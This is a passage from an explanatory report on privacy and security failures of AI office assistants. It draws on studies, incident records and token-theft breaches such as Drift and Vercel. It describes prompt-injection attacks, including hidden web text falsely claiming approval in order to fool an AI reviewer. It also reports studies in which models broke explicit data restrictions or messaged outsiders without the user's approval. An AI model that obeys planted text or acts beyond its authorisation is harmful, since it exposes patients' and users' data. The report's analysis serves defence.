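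Companies cannot yet compare products on a common scale. *MLCommons catalogues 25 privacy risks posed by AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the benchmarking consortium MLCommons has drafted a list of these risks and a six-stage chain for grading incidents. The consortium plans benchmarks for 2027 based on the draft.

### Requests for more than the task needs

An assistant may overshare because someone has told it the information is required. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having a model prepare product offers for fictional customers whose age, gender, income bracket and occupation it could see. A memo in the prompt claimed that the offer needed these details, while a separate policy, which varied in strictness, restricted their use.

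This test simulated an attack, with the memo standing for text that an outsider had planted. An honest organisation can put the same pressure on an assistant by marking a field "required" when the information is only convenient to have. The partner clinic, for example, might mark a patient's occupation as required because it wants the data for its own statistics.

Dong and colleagues tested five DeepSeek and Claude configurations once on each combination of six strengths of pressure and four levels of policy, for a total of 120 sessions. Depending on the model, 20.8% to 75.0% of sessions included a disclosure. When a model disclosed anything, it usually disclosed nearly everything. The 60 sessions with disclosures revealed 195 protected values, an average of 3.25 out of four. The models seem to have accepted or rejected the memo's claim as a whole, without weighing each detail.

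Stricter policies reduced disclosure from 66.7% of sessions at the weakest level to 26.7% at the strictest. Under the strictest policy, the two DeepSeek configurations disclosed nothing, but the three Claude configurations still disclosed data in 8 of 18 sessions. In the 90 sessions with an explicit restriction, the models broke it 40 times. Each model had only 24 sessions, so a single session changes its rate by about four percentage points, and the ranking of the models means little. No data left the test computer, because the researchers recorded the tool calls without carrying them out.

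The result is still a reason not to rely on written instructions alone. If a form field conflicts with a policy, the model has to choose between them on every booking. The clinic could avoid this by having staff review each partner's form once and decide which fields the assistant may fill in.

### Whether more capable assistants leak more

Some disclosures happen in conversation, as when a partner clinic's own assistant might reply to a booking with questions about the patient. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) simulated such exchanges between two language models. They used ten fictional people, with an average of 147 personal facts each, and 49 tasks such as writing to a landlord or an employer. Pairing each person with each of the others for every task gave 4,410 combinations. The researchers used GPT-5 to label which facts were appropriate to share in each task.

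The researchers measured completeness, the proportion of necessary facts that the sending model shared, and leakage, the proportion of inappropriate facts it disclosed. Over six turns of conversation, the sender with the highest completeness shared about 46% of the necessary facts and leaked about 4.7% of the inappropriate ones. Llama 3.1 8B leaked only 0.8% but shared under 25% of the necessary facts. These leakage rates are proportions of facts, not tasks, so they aren't directly comparable with Wang and Zhang's higher rates. If 100 of a person's 147 facts were inappropriate for a task, a 4.7% leakage rate would mean disclosing almost five of them in one conversation.

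Sharma and colleagues found that task capability and leakage were coupled in the seven open-weight models they tested, which had between 4 and 70 billion parameters. Their evidence does not justify their wider conclusion that this coupling is a structural feature of current systems. In Wang and Zhang's test, GPT-5.4 had the lowest leak rate of the five models before any protection was added, and also the highest helpfulness score. The contextual-integrity audit then nearly halved its leak rate, while its helpfulness barely changed, from 2.68 to 2.64. A model that simply says more will also leak more, but a model or auditor with better judgement can reduce leakage with little loss of helpfulness.

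The effect of reasoning fits this reading. The version of Qwen3 8B that reasons before answering shared more overall than the version that does not, and was hardly less selective. It leaked 2.2% of inappropriate facts, compared with 1.8%, and its completeness was higher by almost the same proportion, at 33.0% compared with 27.8%.

Leakage rose up to threefold as conversations lengthened from one turn to six, because each reply gave the sender another opportunity to add something. The clinic's assistant submits a form once and cannot discuss the patient with the recipient, so the partner's assistant cannot draw out more. The clinic would lose this protection if it replaced the form with a chat between the two assistants.

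### Harmless facts that add up

A patient can lose privacy through one inappropriate disclosure, as with the booking form, but also when every disclosure looks appropriate. On 5 October 2026, Google Research's *Open and Emergent Problems in Agentic Privacy and Security* presented a workshop report based on contextual integrity, with open research questions about the system, the model and the user. Nissenbaum, who developed the theory, and the security researcher Dawn Song wrote the report with Google's researchers.

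The Korea Daily's *Agent AI Security* (2026) describes an assistant that tells a restaurant about its user's dietary restrictions and tells a pharmacy when the user takes medication. Both businesses need the information they receive, but a third party who sees both messages may be able to work out the user's illness, even though the assistant never disclosed a diagnosis.

Any check that examines one flow at a time can easily miss the problem in this example, because each message has a suitable recipient and type of information. This includes the audits above if they consider only the outgoing message. Catching the problem requires knowing what the assistant has sent before and who else might see both messages. The checker can keep a record of the assistant's own messages, but it rarely has information about what other people can see.

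Suppose one calendar at the clinic shows room 4 reserved at ten o'clock for a named patient. A specialist nurse's calendar shows the same room reserved at the same time for a first HIV consultation, with the name left out, as the clinic's rules require. Colleagues who can see both calendars can link the diagnosis to the named patient.

An assistant with long-term memory can infer private information by combining facts from separate conversations. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions an appointment date in one conversation and a booking code in another. In a later conversation, a public directory shows that the code stands for a counselling programme at a particular clinic. No single conversation reveals that the user is going to counselling there on that date, but if the user then asks for a packing list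 for the appointment, the assistant may mention the counselling.

The researchers built MemJoin, a set of 288 fictional cases in which the full conversation history supports a sensitive conclusion that no single conversation supports and that the later task doesn't require. They passed the conversations through six memory systems, which store notes from past conversations and retrieve up to five when a new request arrives. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, then did the task three times, with instructions not to volunteer private facts the task didn't require. The researchers counted a case as a disclosure if at least two of the three answers stated the service, place and date and linked them to the right person.

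The memory systems led to disclosures in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, compared with 22.9% when the model received the full text of every past conversation and zero when it had no history. Memory systems protect people partly by omitting facts. LangMem, which had the lowest disclosure rate, supplied all three facts in only 60.2% of trials. But memory can also create disclosures. With A-Mem, the model disclosed the conclusion in 40 cases, including 15 where it had not done so with the full history.

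A filter can't easily prevent this when the assistant stores a note, because a date or a code is harmless at that point. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues found that removing shared identifiers and other clues linking the notes could change whether the model stated the conclusion, even though all the individual facts were still there.

The percentages are less certain because Qwen3.5-9B is a small model and the researchers ran it with reasoning off. It met the criteria for completing the task in only 13.5% to 20.1% of cases. Among answers that completed the task, 2.5% to 8.1% stated the sensitive conclusion, depending on the memory system. A more capable model might disclose less, or it might be better at inferring the sensitive conclusion from the clues.

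### Summaries that outlive the original

An assistant's memory can also keep information after the user deletes its source. In the Google report's example, an assistant reads a personal email and saves a summary in long-term memory. The user later deletes the email, but any salary or family details in the summary remain, and the assistant may use them in another task. The report calls such information "derived knowledge" or a "ghost", according to The Korea Daily.

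A user who deletes an email has good reason to think the information in it is gone. To remove the copy in the assistant's summary too, the software would need a record of which sources each summary drew on. Even with that record, a summary of ten emails is hard to correct after someone deletes one, because the software would have to rewrite it from the other nine, which may no longer exist.

A clinic's assistant can keep outdated patient details in use even without a memory feature. If it copies details from an intake form into the description of a calendar event, they stay there after the patient corrects or withdraws the form. Anyone who later opens the event will see the old details, and the assistant will retrieve them the next time it reads the calendar. Linking the event to the form instead would avoid this, because the link would open the current version, or nothing if the form had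 been withdrawn.

Companies are making assistants' memories larger and more durable. In September 2026, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a memory layer that persists across a user's devices and is meant to make memory in the cloud as private as data stored on a phone. Secure storage keeps other people out of the memory, but it doesn't prevent the assistant from putting a remembered fact into next month's booking form when it shouldn't.

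The report recommends limiting an assistant's information and permissions to what the task needs, asking users before it sends sensitive data, and keeping deleted information from returning through memory. These aims are sensible, but much of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as sensitive. A prompt shown only for sensitive data would probably not have appeared for the restaurant's message or the pharmacy's.

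### A notetaker at a hospital meeting in Ontario

On 23 September 2024, physicians at an Ontario hospital held an online meeting about patients with liver disease. An AI notetaker called Otter.ai joined the meeting, recorded it and emailed the invitees a summary with access to the transcript. None of the physicians present had asked it to. *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, gives these facts from the hospital's own account and adds recommendations.

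The notetaker belonged to a physician who had left the hospital in June 2023. The physician had used a personal email address for the meeting group, against hospital policy, and the organiser had never removed that address from the recurring invitation. More than a year after leaving, the physician installed Otter.ai on a personal device. The tool found the invitation in the physician's personal calendar and used its link to join. Scassa notes in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* that the physician's AI agent attended even though the physician had not attended these meetings since leaving.

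The tool read a calendar, joined a meeting, made a transcript and emailed a summary, all of which are normal functions for such a product. No attacker had planted an instruction. The link in the invitation was enough to let recipients enter the meeting, and the old calendar entry still contained it. A person with the same link might have realised that a former employee should not be in the meeting, but the software had no rule for making that distinction.

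The transcript included the names, diagnoses, medical notes and treatment of seven patients. The email was addressed to 65 people. Fifty-three confirmed that they had deleted it or had never received it, and the other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The hospital told the physician to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording, but the physician did not respond. The commissioner's office concluded that the hospital should have asked Otter.ai directly, because the hospital was responsible for the patients' information.

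The hospital also blocked notetakers on its network and changed its training and policies. The network block would not have prevented this incident if the tool connected from outside the hospital, as the physician's personal account suggests. Two of the office's recommendations come closer to the cause:

- an audit of how the hospital ends the access of departing staff, including calendar invitations;
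- a virtual lobby for every meeting about patients, in which the host admits each participant by hand.

The lobby would help even if the hospital overlooked another old invitation, as long as the host checked the names. The office's letter responds to a reported breach and relies on the hospital's account, so it isn't an independent investigation. It is still strong evidence of how the breach happened, because the hospital had little reason to invent details that embarrassed it. It doesn't show how common such incidents are. The hospital learned of this one only because the tool emailed its summary to everybody, and staff might never have noticed if the summary had gone only to the tool's owner.

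### Copilot and emails labelled confidential

A correctly written rule can still fail. Microsoft lets companies put labels such as "Confidential" on emails and documents, and set a data-loss-prevention policy that bars Copilot from processing anything with a given label. In early 2026, Copilot Chat processed labelled emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite such policies. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's notice to customers, CW1226324, which attributed the failure to "a code issue".

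Customers reported the fault on 21 January, and Microsoft's notice is dated 3 February. A week later, Microsoft said it was rolling out a fix. According to CPO Magazine's *Bug in Copilot AI Tool Creates Summaries of Confidential Emails*, the fault may have affected confidential emails from before 20 February. According to TechInformed, Microsoft did not disclose how many organisations or emails were involved, and public copies of its notices do not show when the fault first appeared.

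The writer at Office365ITPros sent a confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny", then asked Copilot about the project. The fix had arrived by then, and the policy worked. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents. The writer wondered how Microsoft's testing had missed the fault, since every confidential email a person sends normally ends up in Sent Items.

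The direct harm was probably small. Sent messages and drafts usually belong to the person using Copilot, who could have opened them anyway, and the fault did not by itself show one employee's email to anyone else. The indirect risk was greater, because a summary may lose the label of the email it came from. An employee who asked Copilot for a project update and pasted the answer into a message to a supplier might not have known that part of it was confidential.

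The policy was a rule in ordinary software, so it did not depend on a model's judgement. Such a rule is more predictable than an instruction to a model, but it protects only the places where the software applies it. The clinic could test its own rules by placing a harmless record like Project Bunny in every folder and calendar the assistant can reach, and could repeat the test after each update.

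### Wrong dates, wrong recipients and extra steps

Some failures don't involve a secret. The assistant may book an appointment for the wrong knee, on the wrong day or at the wrong clinic. A date such as 03/04 means 3 April in some countries and 4 March in others, and people disagree about which day "next Friday" is. The model has to choose one reading and write it into the tool call, and the calendar service accepts either date because both are valid.

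Small error rates add up over a form. Suppose the assistant has a 99.5% chance of getting each of the eight fields right, independently of the others. The chance that the whole form is right is then 0.995⁸, or about 96.1%. At that rate, a clinic that sent 25 forms a day would send about one with a mistake each day, on average.

Published scores rarely include the numbers a clinic would need for this calculation. Wang and Zhang's average helpfulness score of 2.60 out of 3 measures the quality of the whole action, so it does not show how often an agent chose the wrong date or recipient. Their platform's completion rate of almost 99% measures how often agents reached a final action, whether or not it was the right one.

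Two of the agents' measured habits affect such mistakes. The agents asked the user a question before acting in only 1.3% to 4.6% of tasks, depending on the model. A low rate is fine when requests are clear, but a model that almost never asks will also guess when a patient's name matches two records. The agents also kept going after errors, reaching a final action in 93.3% to 100% of cases where a tool call failed.

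Retrying after an error is usually helpful, but it can produce duplicates. Suppose the partner clinic's system accepts a booking but the confirmation gets lost. The assistant receives an error and submits the form again, so the patient has two appointments. Programmers commonly prevent this by giving each request a unique number, which lets the receiving system recognise a repeat. The booking software has to provide this protection, because the model cannot tell a lost confirmation from a failed booking.

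Researchers have better measurements of how often assistants take steps beyond the request. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's scenarios without a deliberate attack, models wrote to an outsider without the user's approval in 6% to 65% of cases, depending on the model. The scenarios were designed to tempt the models, so a clinic should expect lower rates on ordinary requests. The wide gap between models is still useful to a buyer comparing them, because every model faced the same scenarios.

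*AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) presents Matt Robb's experience as an example of agents acting without their users' knowledge. Robb let Meta's general agent Muse handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, he received an alarming update about a buyer he didn't know.

The clinic's assistant has fewer ways to go beyond its instructions, since it cannot bargain with a buyer or email a stranger, but it can still take unrequested steps with the tools it has. If asked to add a follow-up appointment, it might invite the referring doctor as a courtesy or, if the event tool allows changes, move an existing meeting to make room. The calendar service would email the guests at once, and a correction would reach them only after they had read the first message.

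## Stolen access tokens and the record of real attacks

A thief with the clinic assistant's access token can use the calendar service directly. Criminals have stolen data from many companies this way. There is much less evidence that they have used planted text to extract data from an office assistant, although researchers have repeatedly demonstrated such attacks.

### The life of an access token

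Suppose the receptionist connected the assistant in January and confirmed the sign-in with a code from a phone. Under OAuth, the calendar provider usually issues two credentials. The access token opens the calendar but often expires within an hour or two. The refresh token can't open the calendar, but the assistant's software can exchange it for a new access token whenever the old one expires, without asking the receptionist to sign in again.

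The assistant's maker stores its customers' refresh tokens together on its own servers. Encryption gives limited protection, because the software has to decrypt a token to use it, and an intruder who controls the software can do the same. One break-in at the maker can therefore give an intruder access to the calendars of every clinic it serves.

Only the token's scope limits a thief, who can therefore do more damage than the assistant could. The clinic's assistant has no tool for deleting events, but if its token has Google's calendar.events scope, a thief can delete them. The code from the phone doesn't stop the thief, because the receptionist already entered it in January.

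A grant of access lasts until it expires or until the user, an administrator, the maker or the calendar provider revokes it, even if people stop using the tool. If the clinic tried another scheduling assistant for a week in March, that assistant's maker might still hold a working refresh token in December. Some providers cancel tokens after months of disuse, but a tool that checks the calendar in the background keeps its token in use even if nobody at the clinic remembers installing it.

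### Drift and hundreds of companies' customer records

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites so visitors can contact them. Many companies connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, and some also connected it to email. Salesloft, which owns Drift, held the tokens for these connections.

The intruder reached the tokens through Salesloft's own systems. Salesloft's *Trust Center* gives the findings of Mandiant, the security firm that investigated. Between March and June 2025, the intruder used Salesloft's GitHub account to download code and look for secrets. The intruder then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took customers' OAuth tokens. In September, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account, and Mandiant's closing summary doesn't explain it either.

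*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thief used the tokens from 8 to 18 August to export large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce accounts. The thief then searched the data for passwords and for keys to other cloud services, which could allow further thefts. On 9 August, the thief also used tokens from the Drift Email connection to open a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes.

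Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, though fewer may have lost data. Cloudflare (2025), which sells network and security services, confirmed that the thief had copied the text of its customer support cases. Cloudflare searched that text and found 104 of its own access tokens. It saw no suspicious use of them but replaced them all.

The damage to each customer depended on what it had connected to Drift, as statements from Elastic and Sophos (2025) also illustrate. The Sophos statement covers Secureworks as well.

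| Company | Connection to Drift | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Salesforce | Thief copied the text of support cases |
| Elastic | Email, for one account | One mailbox exposed, Salesforce unaffected |
| Sophos | No direct connection to Salesforce | Much lower risk to customer data |
| Secureworks | Removed in April 2025, with all integrations | No connection left by August |

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Investigators confirmed the theft of email tokens only on 28 August, when Google announced that it had revoked those too. Salesloft took Drift offline from 5 to 16 September, replaced credentials, improved its logs and reduced privileges. Customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys, which are long-lived credentials that customers manage, had to revoke those keys themselves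 at the other services.

The thief never had to fool the chat agent, so even a perfectly obedient model would have made no difference.

### McDonald's applicants: exposure without known theft

About 90% of McDonald's franchisees recruit staff through McHire, a platform from the company Paradox.ai. Its chatbot, Olivia, asks applicants for their contact details and the shifts they can work, then gives them a personality test. In June 2025, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry found a way into the records behind it, which they describe in *Would you like an IDOR with that?*

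They first tried prompt injection on Olivia, but it failed, apparently because the chatbot could give only preset replies. They then tried a login page for Paradox.ai's staff, which accepted "123456" as both username and password. Logging in made them administrators of a test restaurant. Each applicant's record had a number, and when they requested a different number, the system returned another applicant's record. It checked that they were signed in but not whether they were allowed to see that record.

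The records contained applicants' names, email addresses, phone numbers and answers, along with tokens for signing in to McHire as those applicants. One weak password therefore exposed further credentials, though the tokens did not give access to anyone's mailbox.

Carroll and Curry say that the flaw exposed the personal data of more than 64 million applicants. Their test application had a number slightly above 64 million, which suggests how many records existed, but there may have been fewer applicants than records because one person may apply several times. Paradox.ai's *Responsible Security Update* (2025) says that most of the chat records contained no applicant's personal information. Five of the seven records the researchers downloaded did contain such information, but seven records are too few to settle the disagreement.

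Paradox.ai says that nobody but the researchers opened the test account, which had been idle since 2019. If its logs are complete, the flaws exposed an enormous amount of data but nobody stole any. Outsiders can't check the logs, but the company's claim is specific, and no evidence has emerged against it. The password stopped working less than two hours after the researchers reported it, and Paradox.ai confirmed the next day that it had fixed both flaws. It also promised a programme to pay researchers who report other flaws.

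Krebs on Security (2025) reported a separate incident in which malware on a Paradox.ai developer's personal device stole hundreds of passwords in June 2025. A single seven-digit password had once opened Paradox.ai accounts for several large customers, including Pepsi and Lockheed Martin. The malware also took login cookies, small files that keep a browser signed in and that a thief can use much like an access token. One cookie came from the company's central sign-in service and was set to expire in December 2025, although the service could have rejected it sooner.

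Paradox.ai told Krebs on Security that few of the passwords still worked. There is no public evidence that anyone used them to take applicants' records. The theft still makes it harder to accept the company's description of the McDonald's password as an isolated oversight.

### Vercel and one employee's "Allow All"

In June 2025, Context.ai launched an office suite in which AI agents built presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026), an employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel itself was not a customer.

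Trend Micro traces the breach to password-stealing malware at Context.ai in about February 2026. In March, Context.ai discovered an intruder in its cloud environment, hired the security firm CrowdStrike, warned one customer and shut the office suite down. It did not learn until April, with the help of information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens.

According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into internal systems. Those systems held customers' environment variables, the settings a program reads when it runs, which often include passwords and keys. The attacker listed and decrypted the variables that customers had not marked as "sensitive". Vercel calls these "non-sensitive", but it told customers to treat any keys and passwords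 among them as exposed.

The attacker decrypted some data, so its theft is well established, but the extent of the theft is less clear. Vercel first spoke of a limited subset of customers and later found a small number of additional accounts, but gave no totals. It also warned that the break-in at Context.ai might have exposed hundreds of users at many organisations. Vercel and several partners checked the software packages Vercel publishes for other developers and found no tampering.

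In April, Vercel published the identifier of Context.ai's app and urged administrators everywhere to look for it in their Google accounts. Context.ai had already shut down the product, but closing a product doesn't revoke permissions that users granted at Google. Vercel also told affected customers to replace their credentials, introduced stronger defaults for storing variables and declared the incident closed on 16 October 2026.

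Vercel says the attack originated at Context.ai, while Context.ai says Vercel's settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad access. Both can be right, and a change at either company might have stopped the attack. The office suite did far more than a bounded assistant does, but a token stolen from a simple scheduling tool with the same permissions would have given the thief the same access.

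### Planted instructions on the public web

Attackers already use prompt injection. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, reports instructions for AI systems hidden in live malicious websites, with 22 techniques for writing or concealing them. Some of the instructions were meant to delete data, make payments or reveal private information. One page sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. In hidden text, the attacker claimed that a compliance team had already approved the advertisement, so that an AI system reviewing it would let it through. Similar false claims of authority worked very well in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests.

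Unit 42 concludes that attackers are "actively" weaponising the technique. Its evidence shows attempts but doesn't establish how many succeeded. The team rated each attack's severity by what the attacker wanted, because defenders have little information about which attacks succeed. It knew of no confirmed success against an advertisement checker in use. Palo Alto Networks, Unit 42's parent company, sells protection against these attacks.

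A month later, Google published the results of a much broader search. Its researchers looked for known patterns of prompt injection in Common Crawl, a public archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. They then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false alarms, SecurityWeek reports. False alarms were very common because research papers and security articles quote attacks to explain them.

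The genuine cases included jokes, attempts to keep AI agents away or influence search results, and some malicious instructions. A few pages tried to make an assistant delete all the files on its user's computer, but Google thought they were unlikely to succeed. Most seemed to come from individual website authors trying out an idea or playing a prank, and they did not use the advanced methods researchers had published, according to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*.

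Google's search is the better guide to how common such attacks are on ordinary web pages, because it did not begin with sites already known to be malicious. It is less useful to the clinic for judging the risk to its own assistant, because the archive doesn't contain private emails, calendar invitations or submitted intake forms, where an attacker would plant text for an office assistant. Google also left social media for a later study. Its search looked for known patterns, and that method will tend to miss a sentence like the one in Miggo's invitation, which looked like an ordinary request to summarise meetings. The security company Forcepoint, which published its own search in the same week, also relied on telltale phrases.

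The researchers who broke into Gemini, Agentforce and Copilot controlled both the victim's account and the server that received the data, so they could confirm that the whole attack had worked. Someone who finds planted text on a website sees only the first step. The demonstrations therefore show what an attacker can do to a particular product, and web searches for planted text show that people are attempting attacks, but neither measures how often attacks on real victims succeed.

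Criminals may also have had less need for prompt injection because stealing tokens worked so well. The tokens stolen from Drift opened many companies' records at once, and each let the thief reliably export data in bulk. With prompt injection, the planted text has to reach the model at the right moment and get past its training and any filters. The attacker also needs a way to get the data out, sometimes only one web address at a time. This is a guess about motives, and it could stop being true if companies made tokens harder to steal or if AI made injection attacks easier to produce.

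### Why the logs look normal

Cloudflare's account of the Drift theft shows that a victim may notice very little. The thief first signed in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August 2025 with a valid credential and spent parts of several days learning how the data was organised. On 17 August, the thief used an export job to copy the support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the job 24 seconds after it finished. Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August, when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it.

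Cloudflare could then reconstruct the theft almost to the second from the remaining logs. They showed a permitted application reading data it was permitted to read, which is harder to notice than a failed login. The thief had working tokens, and so had no reason to cause a failed login. Salesloft told its partners to investigate any successful connection that used Drift's tokens from an IP address not on Drift's list.

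A prompt injection attack doesn't even come from an unfamiliar network address. If a sentence in an intake form makes the clinic's assistant invite an outsider to an event, the request comes from the assistant's usual servers, with its usual token, while a receptionist is using it. The calendar's log records that the assistant created an event with one guest. To recognise the attack, an investigator would need to see the receptionist's request, the text the model had read and the resulting tool call together. The calendar service has only the tool call. The assistant's maker may have all three, but keeping them means storing more copies of patients' data.

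A company can miss part of a breach even while investigating it, as Context.ai did when it missed the stolen tokens in March. Vercel found signs of compromise in a small number of customer accounts only because the April breach prompted it to search its logs more widely. These signs seemed unrelated to that breach, and the compromise did not appear to have started on Vercel's systems.

A lack of reports is more reassuring when thefts are likely to become public. Suppose an investigator starts with a 50% estimate that criminals have used planted text to steal data from office assistants. Let *d* be the probability that such thefts, if they had happened, would have come to light by now. If there are no reports, the probability that they have happened falls to (1 − *d*) ÷ (2 − *d*). With *d* at 90%, that is about 9%. With *d* at 10%, it is about 47%, so the lack of reports barely changes the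 investigator's estimate.

The true value of *d* probably depends on the size of the theft. A campaign against hundreds of companies gives many people a chance to notice something, and criminals who try to use or sell what they took leave more evidence. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens 12 days after the first known thefts, even though every stolen token was valid. Security companies also have a strong commercial reason to find and announce the first large theft by prompt injection. None has been confirmed, which is some evidence that no such campaign has been running for long.

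It is much weaker evidence about a single clinic. An attacker who wanted one patient's appointments could plant a sentence in a form and would leave behind only one ordinary-looking calendar event. The clinic might delete the event as a mistake, and no other victim would report something similar.

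## Why people trust the assistant more than they should

Planted text and stolen tokens leave few signs in the logs, so the clinic depends on its staff to notice when something goes wrong. How closely they look depends on how much they trust the assistant. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. They call trust above that level overtrust and trust below it distrust.

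People may also trust the assistant to the same degree for every task, even when the risks differ. A receptionist may be right to rely on it to find a free half-hour but wrong to rely on it with an intake form, where a stranger may have planted text.

Trust is an attitude, so researchers often measure behaviour instead. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting an AI system's incorrect predictions, and underreliance as rejecting correct ones. Users must make a further judgement when an assistant acts. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) points out that when an agent sends an email, the user must decide whether the email is correct and whether the agent should have sent one at all.

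### Four mistaken inferences

Much of the overtrust in bounded assistants comes from four inferences, each of which starts from something true.

| Inference | Who mostly draws it | What it overlooks |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow job means little access | The organisation, when it approves the tool, and the user, at the sign-in screen | The token may open a whole mailbox or every calendar the user can see |
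| A familiar vendor means safe content | Both | Strangers write much of what the vendor's product reads |
| Past success means future reliability | The user | The next form may contain an attack, and an update may have changed the assistant |
| An approval step means someone is checking | The organisation | The user may click without reading |

An assistant's past success proves little about its reliability. Suppose the receptionist has checked 200 bookings and found no mistakes. If 1.5% of bookings were wrong, 200 correct ones in a row would still occur about 5% of the time, since 0.985²⁰⁰ is about 0.049. The record can't firmly rule out an error rate of 1.5%, which at 25 forms a day would mean a wrong booking every two or three days. It is even weaker evidence of how the assistant handles attacks, because perhaps none of the 200 forms contained planted text.

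Requiring a person to approve the assistant's work can mislead two people at once. At a clinic, for example, the manager assumes that the receptionist reads each booking form before confirming it. The receptionist may assume that the software would not present a form if anything were wrong with it.

### Granting access

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied how software practitioners decide what to let AI agents do. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others to see whether the same patterns appeared more widely. Of those surveyed, 107 answered the questions about permissions.

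Nearly all respondents (98.1%) said they were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 81.3% were more willing when the access had clear limits. Both preferences make sense for someone worried about damaged files, but they protect less well against leaks, because an assistant that can only read data can still leak it.

Trust in the tool or its vendor, based on experience or reputation, made 57.0% of respondents more willing to grant access. A vendor's reputation is fair evidence of how well it stores data and how quickly it fixes flaws, but weak evidence that the content of an invitation or email is safe, as the attacks on Gemini and Copilot showed.

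The respondents also named things they would never allow, and 58.9% included access to email or other personal information. Office assistants need that access for much of their work, so some of these people might relax the rule for a convenient product. The survey did not record which accounts they had connected.

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people in the United States to make data-sharing choices for an imaginary personal assistant. They removed two participants for invalid answers. Each participant answered 20 questions, and in five of them the assistant asked for some data it did not need. Before each decision, participants saw a warning that the assistant or its tools might collect too much data.

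Participants still overshared more often than they undershared. Only 18.7% made the appropriate choice for at least 90% of the data types they saw. Participants shared a piece of data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the assistant needed it, compared with about 38% when they correctly recognised it as unnecessary. Much of the oversharing therefore came from misunderstanding what the task required, which a clearer privacy warning would not necessarily correct.

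### Approving actions

People grant access once, but approval prompts can appear all day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as the point where people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for approval far more often than a scheduling assistant would.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. In a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026), only three of the 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away.

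With 16 people, these proportions are rough. Even in a random sample, three out of 16 would be compatible with a true share of about 4% to 46%, and this sample wasn't random because Li and colleagues recruited through university mailing lists and LinkedIn. Both studies also relied on people's accounts of their own habits, and most people are reluctant to call themselves careless.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that measured people's attention to approval prompts. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

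Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in finding that people review badly. The testers also worked in a practice environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, and a receptionist handling real patients might take more care. On the other hand, the testers knew someone was evaluating them, and the command was plainly dangerous, while an unfamiliar address in an event's guest list looks much more ordinary.

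Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because even users who read every prompt carefully would approve nearly all of them if nearly all the actions were harmless.

Approval can fail for reasons other than fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had let actions run without prompts. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for even an attentive user to make a sound decision, for example by naming a script without showing what it would do. At the clinic, a prompt that reads only "Send booking form?" would have the same fault.

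### Ten harmful prompts in a year

Suppose a user sees 10,000 approval prompts a year, and one in 1,000, or ten in total, would do harm if approved. A user who notices 20% of the harmful prompts stops two and approves eight. At the 13.6% detection rate in Anthropic's experiment, the user would approve between eight and nine, and at the rate for long sessions, between nine and ten.

The 20% figure is an illustration, but the result doesn't depend much on it. To have even a 50% chance of stopping all ten, the user would need to notice each one about 93% of the time, because 0.933¹⁰ is about 0.5. Missing even one matters when a single approval can send out a week of calendars.

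The same numbers help explain why people stop reading the prompts. Over 250 working days, 10,000 prompts come to 40 a day, and spending ten seconds on each would take almost 28 hours a year. The user would see a harmful one about once every five weeks. Clicking quickly through the rest would save time without causing harm, and the user would seldom find out about a mistake.

Removing 9,000 harmless prompts would save about 25 of those hours. This alone would not stop any more harmful actions, because all ten harmful prompts would be among the remaining 1,000. Any safety benefit depends on whether people then read those prompts more carefully.

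### Letting users write their own rules

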